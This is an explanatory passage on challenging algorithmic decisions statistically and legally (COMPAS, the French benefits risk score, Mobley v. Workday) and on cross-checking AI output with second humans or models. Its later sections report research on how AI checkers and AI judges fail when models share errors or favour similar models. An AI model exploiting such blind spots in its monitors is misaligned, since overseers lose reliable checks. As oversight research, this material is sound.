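Suppose an association of claimants has the records of 200 people born abroad and 200 born in the country. The system flagged 30 of the first group (15%) and 20 of the second (10%). Two samples would rarely show exactly the same rate even if the system treated both groups alike, so the association has to compare the gap with the variation that chance alone would produce. With p1 and p2 as the two rates, n1 and n2 as the group sizes and p as the rate in both groups together, the usual test calculates

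z = (p1 - p2) / √(p(1 - p)(1/n1 + 1/n2)).

Here p is 12.5% and z is 0.05/0.033, or about 1.5. By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which happens about 5% of the time when there is no real difference. If there were no real difference, a gap at least as large as the association's would still arise about 13% of the time, so the agency can plausibly dismiss it as chance.

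With 2,000 records from each group and the same percentages, z is about 4.8. Chance would produce a gap this large fewer than two times in a million. If the true rates are 15% and 10%, a sample of 200 per group has roughly a one-in-three chance of giving a significant result. For an 80% chance, the association would need almost 700 per group. A justified challenge can therefore fail because the association can't get enough records.

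The challengers can still make mistakes with more data. If they try 20 unrelated comparisons and the system treats everyone alike, they still have a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that is "significant" at the 5% level. They should choose the comparison in advance or confirm it on fresh records. They also need to know how the records reached them. If the association asked for letters from people who felt unfairly treated, the flag rate among those who replied is weak evidence of the rate among claimants in general.

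### How large is the difference, and what explains it?

A statistically significant difference may still be tiny. Lawyers and statisticians often measure its size with the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the rate for the most successful group. If an employer invites 30% of younger applicants to an interview and 21% of older ones, the ratio is 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in their 1978 hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

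The rule is only a rough guide. The ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance in a small sample, while even a ratio of 0.97 can be highly statistically significant in a very large one. The rule also works poorly when the harmful outcome is rare. In the benefits example, the favourable outcome is not being flagged, which is the result for 85% of one group and 90% of the other. The ratio is 0.94, well above 0.8, although the first group is investigated one and a half times as often. The ratio would still be above 0.8, at 0.86, if the system flagged only 1% of the second group.

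The challengers must then consider other explanations. The two groups may differ in something that affects the flags, such as the type of income:

| Type of income | Born abroad: flagged | Born in the country: flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |
| Regular | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 75 of 1,500 (5%) |
| All | 300 of 2,000 (15%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) |

Among people with the same type of income, the system flags both groups equally often. The whole gap arises because half of the people born abroad have irregular incomes, compared with a quarter of the others. This explains the gap but does not yet justify it. If claims with irregular incomes contain no more errors than other claims, the system is sending investigators to people born abroad more often for no good reason.

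Challengers and agencies can disagree about which differences to adjust for. Suppose the system flags everyone in one district, and most people there were born abroad. An analysis that compares people only within the same district would find no gap between those born abroad and everyone else, even though the choice of district may be what the challengers object to.

### Submitting invented cases

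Challengers who can query the system, or have its code, can change one detail of a case and see what happens to the result. They do not need thousands of real files for this.

Baum, Biewer and colleagues, in *Taming the AI Monster*, describe software that automates the search. Their example is an imaginary university that scores applicants to a doctoral programme from three figures: the rank of their previous university, their average grade and a test result. For each real applicant, the software looks for invented applicants who are very similar but get a very different score. The system is fair to the real applicant if, for every invented one,

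difference in score ≤ f(difference between the applicants).

The function f sets how much the score may change for a given difference between two people. If f allows a tenth of a grade point to move the score by at most two points but it moves the score by 20, the software alerts the employee in charge, who examines the case. Comparing real applicants only with each other would not be enough, because there may be no applicant whose combination of figures reveals the problem.

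Baum and colleagues designed the method for an overseer inside the organisation, but it needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so outsiders could use it if they were allowed enough queries. Somebody still has to decide which people count as similar. A large jump in the score is not necessarily discrimination, since there may be a good reason for it. The method detects only unfairness that the system itself introduces, so it cannot reveal that the grades were unfair to begin with, or that officials treat two people with the same score differently.

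France's family-benefits offices give recipients a risk score and use it to choose whose files to check. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, obtained the code of earlier versions of the score and published an analysis in 2023. The group calculated scores for invented households and found that low income, unemployment, receipt of minimum-income support and residence in a poor neighbourhood all raised the score. The benefits agency did not release the version then in use, so the group could not establish how far these factors still affected the score.

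*L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main objections to the score. Critics say that it reproduces or increases social bias, that its exact criteria are secret, and that it replaces concrete evidence with a probability. They also say that many of the supposed frauds it uncovers are honest mistakes by people unfamiliar with official procedures, who may then have to repay money they need to live on. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The case was still pending in 2025.

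Testing the code on an invented household shows, with no sampling error, how it responds to a characteristic, but not how many real households have that characteristic or how many of them the offices investigated. The agency could also reply that people with higher scores do receive more overpayments. If that is true, the two sides have to settle what equal treatment means for groups whose average risk differs.

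### When two measures of fairness conflict

This question was central to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants as lower risk.

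Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a given score meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides had calculated correctly from the same records. ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they reoffended and compared their scores, while Northpointe grouped them by score and compared how often they reoffended.

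Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), proved that an imperfect score cannot satisfy all the relevant conditions if the groups reoffend at different rates. Let b be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. Let v be the share of flagged people who reoffend, and let m be the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. In a group of one person per unit, the score correctly flags b(1 - m). Since a share v of all flags is correct, the number of wrong flags is b(1 - m) × (1 - v)/v. Dividing by 1 - b, the number who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

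false positive rate = b/(1 - b) × (1 - v)/v × (1 - m).

If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that finds the same share of reoffenders in each group, and is right about the same share of the people it flags, must have different false positive rates for the two groups. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 in another. In both groups, the score finds 60% of reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. It then wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend in the first group (40%), and 80 of the 800 in the second (10%).

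| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

A developer could equalise the last row, but only by making the score less reliable for one group or by missing more of that group's reoffenders. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with many levels in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

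The proof means that challengers have to say which measure they consider important and why. A benefits association might reasonably choose the false positive rate, because innocent claimants bear the burden of unnecessary investigations. Even with the proof, COMPAS may be unfair and some disparities may be avoidable, because a system can be worse than it needs to be on all of these measures. The base rate may also be biased, since the records contain only offences that led to charges, and the police may watch some groups more closely than others.

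### How hard it is to get the data

ProPublica could make its comparison because a public records request succeeded. Ducros and colleagues tested whether similar requests would succeed in France. Since 2016, French law has required public authorities to tell people when a decision about them is based on an algorithm, and to explain the algorithm's rules and main features on request. Other provisions cover the logic of automated decisions and access to source code.

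In 2023, researchers and students used these rights to request information about 14 algorithms, from one in a metro turnstile to one that estimates the risk of tax fraud. They received six substantive replies, five of which were refusals. The only positive reply came from the public employment service, then called Pôle emploi, which released the code it used to prioritise emails from job seekers. The sample was too small and selective to give a reliable national success rate, but the result suggests that a legal right to information often produces nothing usable.

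Ducros and colleagues then examined 163 court judgments from June 2022 to August 2024 that dealt with the duty to tell people about an algorithm. All but two concerned social benefits, mostly demands for repayment. A single lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, represented the claimant in 90% of the cases. The argument succeeded once, in December 2022, when a court in Cergy-Pontoise held that the missing notice made a demand to repay housing benefit unlawful.

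In almost all the other cases, the courts treated the choice of whom to investigate as separate from the decision that followed. An algorithm might have selected the claimant, but an official examined the file and demanded the money, so the courts considered that the decision did not rest on an algorithm. In five judgments, the courts criticised claimants for not proving that an algorithm had played a part, although the authorities had given them no notice that could have revealed it. These figures do not measure the success rate of requests for data, because nearly all the claimants used the missing notice as one of several arguments against repayment. Ducros and colleagues found only two judgments on access to source code in the whole period.

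European law may eventually weaken the courts' distinction. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if it significantly affects the person. Ducros and colleagues suggest that French claimants might do better to challenge the targeting directly. However, no French judge had yet ruled on whether the same reasoning applies to benefits.

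Many people never make a request. *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report by the Défenseur des droits, the French authority that handles complaints about public services, notes that the authority receives few complaints about algorithms. People contest the result rather than the automated process behind it, because they cannot see that process. A small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a system works well.

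### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, a group of job applicants is attempting a statistical challenge to software that hundreds of employers use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and that all of them rejected him, in some cases within hours (BIN 1340, Dayton, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race. Workday denies discrimination and says its tools assess only qualifications and its customers control whom they reject.

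Judge Rita Lin did not allow the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but she let the case continue on a theory of disparate impact. Under this theory, the plaintiffs must show that an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, but they don't have to prove intent. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement. Private lawsuits like this one have therefore become more important.

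In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California) records that four further plaintiffs allege employers rejected nearly all of their hundreds of applications without an interview. She considered the effect on older applicants "susceptible to common proof" (quoted in MLex, *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status*, 2025). The plaintiffs did not have to prove much at this stage. The court applies a stricter standard once the parties have exchanged evidence (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025).

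More than 15,000 people have since joined. In September 2026, the plaintiffs also asked the court to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability, which could cover millions of applicants. They argue that the case is too expensive and complex for people to bring alone (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). They also say that Workday used the same screening technology for all its customers, so the court can decide once for everyone whether that technology has a discriminatory effect, according to lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

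Workday opposed the request on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to dissolve the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says that the case concerns three features, that two companies built them and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says that for most of the 15,000 people there is no evidence that any of these features scored or sorted them. If Workday is right, many of the rejections came from other systems or human recruiters and cannot be included in the comparison.

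The 15,000 people who joined the lawsuit give it financial and political weight, but their rejections alone can't show whether the tools disadvantage older applicants, since all of them are over 40 and joined because employers had turned them down. To test this, an expert needs the success rates of younger and older people who applied for similar jobs. There is plenty of data in principle, as the plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024. But Workday says the records the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and that their expert therefore did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation.

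Workday has tested its products for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the data. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that a judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data. Workday can therefore say publicly that it tests for bias, while the plaintiffs have to build their own analysis from incomplete records.

Workday also compares employers that used the features with employers that did not. The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled at least one of the features and from almost 500 that had enabled none. This comparison reveals little about whether the features lowered anyone's chances, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will report rejections from nearly everywhere. It would be strong evidence if it covered all applicants. A better test would compare the gap in outcomes between older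 and younger applicants at the two kinds of employer.

As of November 2026, the court had not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she dissolves the age group, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Each would then have to pay for an analysis of millions of applications to support a claim about their own.

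### What people need in order to contest

Most of the evidence on contesting decisions concerns courts and formal requests. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) instead interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, and asked them to imagine that a system designed for the city of Amsterdam had identified their home as a possible illegal holiday rental. The city intended the system to estimate the probability that a reported address was an illegal rental, but had not put it into use.

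The participants wanted information that would help them understand the decision and do something about it. They did not expect a written explanation to be enough, and wanted to discuss it with officials or outside advisers. They also asked for practical support from the authority and from others in the same position, and wanted to know who was responsible for each part of the process. Yurrita and colleagues conclude that contesting a decision takes cooperation and involves more than an individual appeal.

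The study was small, and its participants were reacting to an imagined accusation. People who depend on benefits may have less time, money or confidence than people who let out a home. Still, contact with others in the same position, which participants wanted, would help with a statistical challenge, because an association can collect cases from many claimants and pay for a lawyer and a statistician.

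### A right to contest or rules for the whole system

Lawmakers differ on who should bring problems to light. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right to contest certain decisions that a machine makes alone. Brazil's data protection law includes a right to request a review. US proposals have concentrated on rules for the whole system, such as audits and assessments of its likely effects before use.

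Supporters of an individual right can point out that people often know facts the system lacks. The delivery worker knows that the 6,000 euros came from her aunt, and an audit of averages will not reveal that in time to help her. A hearing also gives her a say in a decision about her own life.

Critics reply that such a right puts the work on the people least able to do it. They have to notice the error, understand an opaque system and persuade an official who may trust the machine too much. Appeals also cost the agency some of the time that automation was supposed to save. And each successful appeal may correct one decision while the system continues to make the same mistake in thousands of other files. An audit protects people who never complain, provided that the auditor looks for the right problem and can make the agency act. (Outside auditors may have access to records that claimants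 cannot get.)

Individual appeals and reviews of the whole system catch different failures. If the system confuses a claimant's income with that of someone who has the same name, there may be no pattern to find, and she needs an appeal. If it flags people born abroad one and a half times as often as other people, every flag may survive an appeal because the stated reason is true, so somebody has to examine the system as a whole. An agency can connect the two approaches by recording why appeals succeed and searching its other files for the same fault. It should not use the number of appeals to measure how many errors there are, since people differ in how readily they complain.

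In the French repayment cases, the algorithm's choice of whom to investigate affected the claimants, but the courts did not treat that choice as part of the decision claimants could contest. An audit of the final decisions might not have helped them either. Each demand was correct if the claimant really had received too much money, even if the offices were much less likely to discover the same mistake in a richer household.

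### Excess flags, small groups and equal errors

Proving a disparity does not identify the people it harmed. The benefits system flagged 300 of 2,000 people born abroad, compared with 200 of 2,000 (10%) in the other group. Even if nothing justifies the difference, no one can tell from these figures which 100 of the 300 would not have been investigated at the lower rate. A court could order the agency to change the system on this evidence, but to decide who should get money back, officers would need to review all 300 files, which would take 150 hours at 30 minutes each.

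Small groups may be unable to prove even a large disparity. If the system flags nine of the only 60 claimants who speak a certain language at home (15%) and 10% of 100,000 other claimants, the z-score is only about 1.3. A larger comparison group would hardly change this result, and the agency has no more records to supply. The 60 people can wait for more decisions, combine several years of data or submit invented cases that differ only in language. Merging them with other small groups gives a larger sample but may hide the problem if the system treats those groups well.

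Comparisons between groups also miss errors that affect everyone equally. If the system misapplies a rule and wrongly refuses 8% of claimants in both groups, the selection-rate ratio is 1. A successful appeal or the agency's own random sample could reveal the mistake. For the same reason, an agency can remove a disparity without helping anyone. If it raised the flag rate for people born in the country from 10% to 15%, the two groups would be equal, but 100 more people would face investigation and the 300 people born abroad would be no better off.

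## Having a second person or a second system check the work

An officer who decides a claim from scratch may notice a mistake that affects all groups equally. The agency can afford this kind of cross-check only for selected claims. A second AI system could check every claim at much lower cost, but this helps only if the two systems make different mistakes.

### From two judgements to one decision

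In a cross-check, two judges receive the same input, such as a claimant's complete file, and decide separately. Someone then compares the decisions and, if they differ, follows a rule the agency set in advance.

The judgements are most clearly separate when the checker works blind, without knowing what the system or a colleague decided. A checker who sees the earlier decision can work faster and concentrate on its weak points, but may also drift towards it, as the research on automation bias suggests. (Debate between AI models works differently, because each model responds to the other's arguments.)

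The rule for handling disagreements should depend on which mistakes do more harm. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention a Swedish railway that ran two signalling programs and switched the signals to red whenever their results differed. A stopped train is usually safe. The benefits agency has no equally safe default, because holding back a payment may leave a claimant unable to pay the rent.

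Suppose two officers separately review 1,000 of the system's decisions, of which 20 are wrong. Each officer misses 10% of the wrong decisions and rejects 5% of the correct ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. The table shows the average results under different rules.

| Rule | Wrong decisions found | Correct decisions rejected | Officer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer reviews alone | 18.0 | 49.0 | 500 |
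| Reject if either officer objects | 19.8 | 95.6 | 1,000 |
| Reject only if both object | 16.2 | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| A third officer settles disagreements | 19.4 | 7.1 | 1,048 |

The third officer has to review about 97 claims, and the system's decision is wrong in only about four of them. This rule finds nearly all the errors with few false rejections, but it takes more than twice as long as a single review. With 1,000 hours, the agency could instead have one officer review each of 2,000 claims and find about 36 errors. A second officer is therefore most useful where a single wrong verdict would do serious harm.

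### How often both checkers miss the same error

The table assumes that the officers' mistakes are unrelated. To drop this assumption, let q be the share of errors that each checker misses, and let r be the error correlation, which is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same errors. For each error, record a 1 if a checker misses it and a 0 otherwise. The correlation between the two checkers' records is

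r = (share both miss - q^2) / (q(1 - q)),

and rearranging this gives

share both miss = q^2 + r q(1 - q).

Suppose two officers check the same 1,000 wrong decisions and each misses 10% of them, or 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second officer catches 90 of the 100 that the first missed, so both miss 1% of the errors. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the second officer catches only 45 of the 100, and both miss 5.5%.

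A less careful checker can therefore be the better choice. Someone who misses half of all errors, but whose misses are independent of the first officer's, leaves 10% × 50% = 5% of errors undetected. A second officer who misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first officer's, leaves slightly more.

The agency can't find r by checking how much the officers agree. Statisticians sometimes estimate the total number of errors by multiplying the numbers that two checkers found and dividing by the number that both found. If two officers each find 900 of 1,000 errors independently, they have 810 in common, and the estimate is 900 × 900/810 = 1,000, which is correct. With r at 0.5, they have 855 in common and the estimate falls to 947. Together they have found 945, so the agency would conclude that about two errors remain when there are 55. To measure r, the agency needs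 claims whose correct outcome it knows from another source, such as successful appeals or test claims with deliberate errors.

### Programs written by separate teams

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program separately from the same specification, all the programs process the same input, and the system uses the majority result. Software engineers once hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. The method can make a system very reliable if the programs fail independently.

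Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

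Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed.

Even a weak correlation matters a great deal when failures are rare. In one pair of programs, the one from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 times and the one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936 times. If these failures had been unrelated, both programs would have failed together about twice in a million cases, but they did so 325 times. The error correlation for this pair is only about 0.22, yet joint failures were roughly 150 times as frequent as they would have been with no correlation.

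About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several students who used angles to test whether three points lie on a straight line checked for an angle of zero but forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a gap in the students' understanding of geometry, since ambiguities in the specification had already been removed after an earlier experiment. Even the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one application. They said they had shown that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming as if failures were independent, but had not shown the method to be useless.

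Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They had 23 models write the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. In a million further cases, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

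Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. They had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost on a line, that circle is enormous, though a much smaller one would cover them. Using different programming languages did not prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

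Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. However, more than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two sound programs easily outvote one like that. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases, apparently because at least two of the three programs shared a fault. A second or third program therefore protects well against one team's blunder, but much less against errors in a part of the task that most teams find difficult.

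### Whether different language models make different mistakes

An agency might buy its checking system from a different company, hoping the two systems will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how well this works in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 71 models' answers to about 14,000, and had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions.

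For the multiple-choice questions, the measure was how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. This is the dangerous case, because two different wrong answers would at least alert someone. On the set with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance, since each question had three wrong options. On the larger set, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

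Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to almost all of these, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. The fact that a second system comes from a different supplier is therefore weak evidence that it will catch the first one's mistakes.

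Similar errors also make it harder for someone rejected by one organisation to be accepted by another. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers using randomly chosen language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers' rankings had been unrelated. Some of this overlap is legitimate, since good screening tools should all rank unsuitable applicants low.

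Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It counts two models as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong, and subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement).

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. When the models are equally accurate, this number equals r in the joint-miss formula. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability each model gives to every option.

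Goel and colleagues compared the mistakes of 130 models, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty alone did not explain the trend.

Similar mistakes also distort AI judges' verdicts. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy.

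Kim and colleagues observed that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts any wrong answer it would also have given. It also underrates more accurate models, because it rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong. An agency that keeps an old model to check a better new one should therefore expect it to reject many correct answers.

These studies date from 2025 and rely largely on multiple-choice questions, but two papers from 2026 report similar patterns on other material. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made predictions on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training hardly changed it. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These correlations describe the size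 and direction of errors, so they cannot be used as r in the joint-miss formula. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Even if two models share many errors, the cases where they disagree may be worth a human review. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested an inexpensive way to find them. One model answers a question, and a second model reads the question and the answer without writing anything itself. At each token of the answer, it calculates how probable that token seemed. The score, called cross-model perplexity, is

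exp(-average of ln(probability of each token)).

For a one-token answer, the score is 2 if the checking model gave the token a probability of 50%, and 100 if the probability was 1%. A high score means the checking model assigned most of the probability to other answers.

Gorbett and Jana measured how well the score separates wrong answers from correct ones using AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the score's AUC averaged 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the first model's uncertainty about its own answer alone. A model's own uncertainty gives no warning when the model is confident but wrong.

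On MMLU, the score also worked about as well with a checking model only slightly more accurate than the first as with a much more accurate one. The best results came from pairing models of similar size from different families. Models of similar size could still differ in accuracy. In one of the most successful pairs, the first model answered 56% of the questions correctly and the checking model 72%.

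On TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, a much more accurate checker did help, by contrast, with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.59 for checkers close to the first model's level. In one pair whose accuracy differed by one percentage point, the AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the checker needs knowledge the first model lacks, and a model of similar ability may not have it. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the quality of the warning had no clear relationship with the checker's accuracy, and the warning was only slightly better than the first model's own uncertainty (0.62 compared with 0.58).

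Another test was a blind cross-check, in which the second model answered the question itself and a program compared the two answers. The table shows the average AUC for pairs where the checking model was at least five percentage points more accurate than the model it checked.

| Test | Checker reads the first answer | Checker answers separately |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.749 | 0.756 |
| TriviaQA with a reference text | 0.679 | 0.782 |
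| TriviaQA without a text | 0.761 | 0.789 |
| GSM8K | 0.623 | 0.898 |

In the blind check, the checker writes a separate solution without seeing the original. This was hardly better than reading the original on multiple-choice questions, but it was far better on arithmetic, where a checker that only reads a fluent but mistaken calculation may find every word plausible. The blind check takes much more computing, but it is probably worthwhile for tasks with many steps.

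These results are compatible with those of Kim and Goel and their colleagues. Gorbett and Jana's models had at most eight billion weights and made many mistakes that their partners did not share. If more accurate models' mistakes overlap more, disagreement will reveal a smaller share of them. The experiments did not include the most capable current models, and the checker was never weaker than the model it checked.

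### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast cancer screening provides unusually good evidence on cross-checks because the cancers that radiologists miss are usually discovered later. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements, as *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* explains. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

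*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms whose second readers did not know the first reader's verdict. The first readers called back 2,928 women for further tests and found 616 cancers. The second readers called back another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. Finding each additional cancer therefore took about 1,200 extra readings and produced six to seven false alarms.

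Readers who can see a colleague's verdict appear to copy it. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, second readers who were not blinded seemed inclined to recall women whom the first reader had already recalled. Because the two readers then agreed, the third reader never saw the case, and more healthy women had to return for tests. The effect of blinding depends on the rule for disagreements. Where a programme recalls every woman whom either reader flags, earlier research suggests that blind reading increases the number of both cancers found and false alarms.

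The largest trial of AI in mammography screening is the Swedish MASAI study, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the system rated each mammogram's risk to determine whether one radiologist would read it (low or intermediate risk) or two (high risk). The radiologists could see suspicious areas that the system had marked, so the AI was not a blind check on their readings.

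According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Some of the additional tumours might never have caused symptoms, so the higher detection rate does not by itself prove that screening misses fewer dangerous cancers. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round.

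*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if the confidence interval ruled out a rate more than 20% higher, which it did. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

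Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall, was 98.5% in both groups. Even with two radiologists, about a quarter of the cancers in the standard group were found only after screening, although some may not have been visible on the mammogram.

Gommers and colleagues' results support concentrating second readings on high-risk images, at least with this AI system and these radiologists. The benefits agency could likewise give its riskiest claims to two officers. But if its risk score misses a kind of error, claims with that error will go to only one officer. Such misses could be measured in Sweden because the women's later diagnoses were on record. The agency would have to review a random sample of its low-risk claims to measure its own.

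Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, was closer to a blind cross-check. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the trial's radiologists did not see the AI system's result. One radiologist with the AI system detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. An AI checker can therefore replace one of two human readers without obvious harm in this setting, where the task is narrow and researchers have measured both kinds of reader against confirmed diagnoses.

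### Two people for a biometric match

The EU's AI Act requires a second human check for one use of AI, remote biometric identification, which can involve comparing faces in camera footage with a database of wanted people. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before an organisation acts on it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed it to 2 December 2027.

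Two verifiers will catch some slips that one would miss, but their errors are likely to be correlated. The system searches a large database for the most similar face, so when it is wrong, it tends to propose someone who looks like the person in the footage. That resemblance can mislead both verifiers. The London police officers in Green's review had this kind of task and accepted far too many matches.

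The Act requires separate verification but does not say that the verifiers must work without knowing which match the system proposed. An organisation could go further by showing each verifier several similar faces, without saying which one the system chose or what the other verifier decided. It could also look for evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as proof that the person was somewhere else.

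### Who can settle a disagreement

A cross-check can produce the right answer without showing which answer is right. In the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the best single model scored 90.5% and a majority vote of all 15 only 84.3%. For many questions, someone who knew the law would have had to recognise the correct minority answer.

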